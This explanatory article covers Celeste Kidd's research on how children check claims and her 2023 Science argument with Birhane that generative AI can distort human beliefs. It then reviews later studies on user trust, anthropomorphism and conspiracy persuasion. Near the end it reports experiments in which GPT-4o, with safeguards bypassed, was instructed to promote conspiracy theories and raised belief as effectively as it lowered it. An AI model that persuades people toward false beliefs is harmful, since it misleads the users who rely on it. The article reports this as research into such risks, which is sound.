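The claim was true, so no child had a chance to catch a false one. The paper's statement that these children are better at catching misinformation rests on a simulation. The researchers took the number of zorpies each child had checked and calculated how often that child would have found a counterexample. If two of the 20 zorpies had the wrong number of eyes, a child who checked two would find at least one of them 19 percent of the time. A child who checked three would find one 28 percent of the time, and a child who checked all 20 would always find one. The simulation assumes that children would recognize a counterexample and reject the claim.

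Checking was also far easier than it is online, because the children had all the evidence in front of them, could trust what they saw and needed only to tap. The false statements were blatant, and the pictures beside them showed the truth. Orticio and colleagues acknowledge that errors children can't detect probably won't make them more careful. They did not preregister either experiment, and the experimenters knew which group each child was in. It is unclear whether the children distrusted the book or search engine, the computer or the experimenter.

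The researchers nonetheless suggest that giving children only carefully filtered information may be a mistake, because it denies them practice at doubting. Their results are consistent with that, but checking very little is a sensible response to a source that has always been right. It becomes a problem if children keep the habit with a less reliable source, and neither experiment switched children between sources. Studies of adults are mixed. One found that people who had seen blatant misinformation were less likely to fall for subtler kinds, but later attempts to replicate it failed. Others found that adults who saw mostly false news began to reject true headlines too.

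Orticio and colleagues have more confidence in teaching children where to find evidence and how to weigh it than in "inoculation," in which people see weakened examples of misleading arguments in advance. They criticize inoculation partly because its effects disappear within 48 hours unless reinforced. They ran their own test right after the animal statements, so it is not known whether the extra checking would last longer than that.

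## How she came to write about AI, and what she argues

On December 9, 2019, Kidd presented her research in the opening keynote at NeurIPS, the largest annual conference on AI research. In the published abstract for the talk, "How to Know," she said she would explain how attention, curiosity and metacognition guide learning, and why people sometimes hold beliefs that don't fit the evidence. She also planned to discuss how designers could use this knowledge to build systems that give people better access to the truth.

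Kidd told the audience that no technology platform is neutral, VentureBeat reported. She was concerned about recommendation systems, the software that picks which video or post a person sees next. Companies often design these systems to maximize engagement, and according to VentureBeat, she warned that they can quickly lead people to believe falsehoods. The warning follows from her view that knowledge is a guess from a small sample, because whoever picks the sample influences the guess.

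She ended the talk by addressing a fear among some men in machine learning that being alone with a female colleague could lead to a false accusation of harassment and end their careers. Kidd called this a misperception and said that it harms women, who lose mentoring when men act on it. The audience gave her a standing ovation.

In interviews published the next month, Kidd criticized toolmakers who disclaim responsibility for how people use their tools. She called it "a dishonest stance" for them to say they are not the moderators of truth. She also rejected the idea that neural networks are black boxes that nobody can understand. She said that brains are black boxes too, and that researchers have learned a lot about how they work. She discussed the talk again on the machine-learning podcast TWIML, in the episode *How to Know with Celeste Kidd*.

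Her interview with Imbue came out on November 22, 2022, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it she said that people "disengage" when they become very certain of something, and are then hard to motivate to revise the belief. Seven months later, this idea was central to her article on generative AI.

She has continued to speak publicly about AI and belief. She was the guest on the first episode of *AI Skeptics*, a podcast by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil and Jake Appel, which O'Neil announced in *New podcast!! AI Skeptics* (2026) on her blog, mathbabe. Kidd returned in March 2026 for an episode that O'Neil described in another mathbabe post, *AI Skeptics* (2026), as a conversation about how people change their minds.

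### The argument in *Science*

Kidd and Abeba Birhane published "How AI can distort human beliefs" in *Science* in June 2023. Birhane, a cognitive scientist at the Mozilla Foundation and Trinity College Dublin, had written about bias in AI systems. The paper pointed out that generative models produce fabrications and stereotypes in ordinary use, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Some developers had admitted this but suggested that people had to use the systems to reveal the problems. Kidd and Birhane objected that fixing a model does not help people who have already believed it, and based this objection on three claims about human psychology.

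The first is that people form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable. Kidd and Birhane cite a 2001 study by Sabbagh and Baldwin in which children learned better from someone who claimed to know the subject than from someone who didn't. People often signal doubt by saying "I think," pausing or correcting themselves. Kidd and Birhane wrote that generative models give fluent, confident answers without any of these signals. They rejected human error rates as a standard for judging AI because a person's mistakes often come with a warning. Kidd's own study of "uh" had shown that toddlers respond to hesitation, but the article doesn't cite it.

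People also readily see minds in things that have none. In a 1944 experiment, viewers saw intentions in the movements of simple geometric shapes. Kidd and Birhane expected users to treat chatbots as knowledgeable agents in the same way, and so to believe them faster and with more certainty. They added that companies have a financial interest in encouraging this by presenting their products as intelligent, empathetic or even childlike.

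The second claim is that repetition strengthens false beliefs, even when they contradict what a person already knows. Companies were adding generative AI to search engines and phones, so people would encounter its errors more often. Its output also ends up on the web, where developers collect training data for later models. Repetition seems a bigger problem for bias than for fabrication, because an image generator may draw doctors as men nearly every time, while a chatbot may invent a different false reference for each user.

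Kidd and Birhane give an example of repeated bias from the courts, where some judges use software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. If the software keeps giving Black defendants higher scores than white defendants with the same criminal history, a judge may learn to expect that difference and keep expecting it after the court stops using the software.

The third claim is that people ask a chatbot a question when they are uncertain, which is also when they are easiest to influence. The answer reduces their uncertainty and their curiosity, so they give less weight to later evidence. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and it wrongly answers yes. The developer may correct the error a week later, but by then the man thinks he knows the answer, has no reason to ask again, and may have told his neighbor.

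Kidd and Birhane concluded that false beliefs from generative AI are hard to correct, both in one person and across a population. They called for researchers to measure the effects while the technology was still new. They wanted studies to give high priority to children, because children know less and are more inclined to treat technology as human, and to focus on marginalized groups, because fabrications and stereotypes affect them most.

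They proposed that independent auditors measure how much users trust a model as well as how often it is wrong. For example, if a hypothetical model gives false answers 2 percent of the time and users believe 90 percent of them, it creates 18 false beliefs per 1,000 answers. A second model that is wrong 5 percent of the time, but whose users believe 30 percent of its false answers, creates only 15. An audit of accuracy alone would rate the second model much worse.

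Only the third claim draws on experiments from Kidd's lab, and they support it indirectly. The article cites the "daxxy" experiment, in which people's certainty followed their recent success, and Wade and Kidd's trivia experiment, in which curiosity was weakly related to what people thought they knew. The researchers did not give anyone a false answer and then try to correct it in either experiment. Kidd and Birhane cite Kidd and Hayden's review, which is about curiosity, for the claim that a faulty belief can spread through a population indefinitely.

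None of the 15 works they cite measured how a generative model changed its users' beliefs. Their argument is therefore a prediction from older psychology research, as their call for new studies implies. The title of Trinity College Dublin's press release, *Generative AI models are encoding biases and negative stereotypes in their users*, states the prediction as fact.

### Confidence and trust

Later experiments have tested parts of the prediction. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether people can tell when a chatbot is right. The 301 participants, all in the United States, saw exam or trivia questions, each with a model's answer and usually an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from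 the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Ordinary users don't see those probabilities.

The models' confidence was a fairly good guide to whether an answer was correct. If one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one would have the higher confidence 75 to 78 percent of the time, depending on the model. Participants who saw the models' normal explanations scored 59 to 60 percent on the same measure, where guessing would give 50. They tended to overestimate how accurate the models were. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

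These results and a second set of experiments support Kidd and Birhane's point about missing signals of doubt. In the second set, participants trusted an answer less when its explanation began with words such as "I am not sure." When the researchers counted only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants' estimates were more accurate. The overestimates may be smaller in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly, so someone used to a more reliable chatbot would naturally guess too high.

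Kidd and Birhane also wrote that generative models had no representation of uncertainty. That was too strong even for the models of the time. Steyvers and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, among other models, and found that it had a usable measure of uncertainty but that its normal explanations didn't convey it to users.

A model can also show uncertainty by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge, originally had 6,000 questions in six fields. A model gains points for correct answers and loses points for wrong ones, but loses none for declining. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

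The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. Suppose two models each know the answers to half the questions. One guesses wrongly on the rest and scores 0, while the other declines to answer them and scores higher. Developers who want a good score therefore have a reason to build models that admit ignorance. The test doesn't measure how sure a model sounds when it guesses.

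Kidd and Birhane's point about seeing minds in machines has held up less well. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults how conscious they thought ChatGPT was and had them rate its capacity for 20 mental states, such as planning, memory, happiness and guilt. In a separate task, participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT and could change their answer. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62 percent of the time.

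When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58 percent of the time. Those who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were no more likely to switch, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). Those who considered it more intelligent switched more often, while those who credited it with more feelings switched somewhat less. Kidd and Birhane had written that people readily see models as "knowledgeable, intentional agents," but seeing a model as knowledgeable may affect people differently from seeing it as intentional. The study was correlational, and Colombatto and colleagues acknowledge that attributing feelings to ChatGPT may matter more when people want personal advice, such as about a relationship.

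The same experiment suggests a problem with auditing trust by asking users about it. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow its advice more. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found that a model's perceived warmth, empathy and competence predicted trust across more than 2,000 conversations. That result is closer to what Kidd and Birhane expected, but it concerns how people perceived the models, and auditors would also need to observe what users do.

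### Whether corrections come too late

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of whether people can revise a confident belief. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in one. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. Participants in a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model instead. The conversations averaged about eight minutes.

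In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. The difference was 12.3 points in the second experiment. Belief fell by about a fifth in each treatment group. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker evaluated claims the model had made and rated 99.2 percent of them true and none false.

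So even confident beliefs can change, and the change can last, but it was only partial. In the first experiment, only 27 percent of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the scale. The experiment also bypassed the obstacle Kidd had described to Imbue, that people who are certain have little motivation to reconsider. The researchers gave participants counterarguments that they would have had to look for themselves outside a study.

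Chatbots can also strengthen false beliefs, and there is now direct evidence of a kind that Kidd and Birhane lacked in 2023. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, the state in which Kidd and Birhane think people are most open to influence. The researchers told GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory. With its safeguards bypassed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had very similar effects. Participants also rated the model more positively when it promoted the theory.

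A revised version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), covers several newer models, and some of its results are more reassuring. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, which counts against the claim that people stop being open to new information once they have an answer. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do it. Participants also wrote mock social media posts, which improved a lot after conversations that debunked a conspiracy but changed little after conversations that promoted one. If people behave the same way online, false beliefs from a chatbot may spread less than Kidd and Birhane feared.

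In these experiments, however, the researchers told the models which side to argue, whereas Kidd and Birhane worried about unintended errors. Such errors usually come without a sustained argument, which could make them less persuasive, but users may also be less alert to them.

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt's *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) offers a definition that covers such everyday cases. By this definition, a person has fully handed over a belief to AI when the model's output helped cause the belief, the person acts on it, and it persists. In one example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, goes to the upmarket store it suggests and keeps shopping there. Kidd and Birhane's prediction depends most on persistence, which the paper does not test because it is theoretical.
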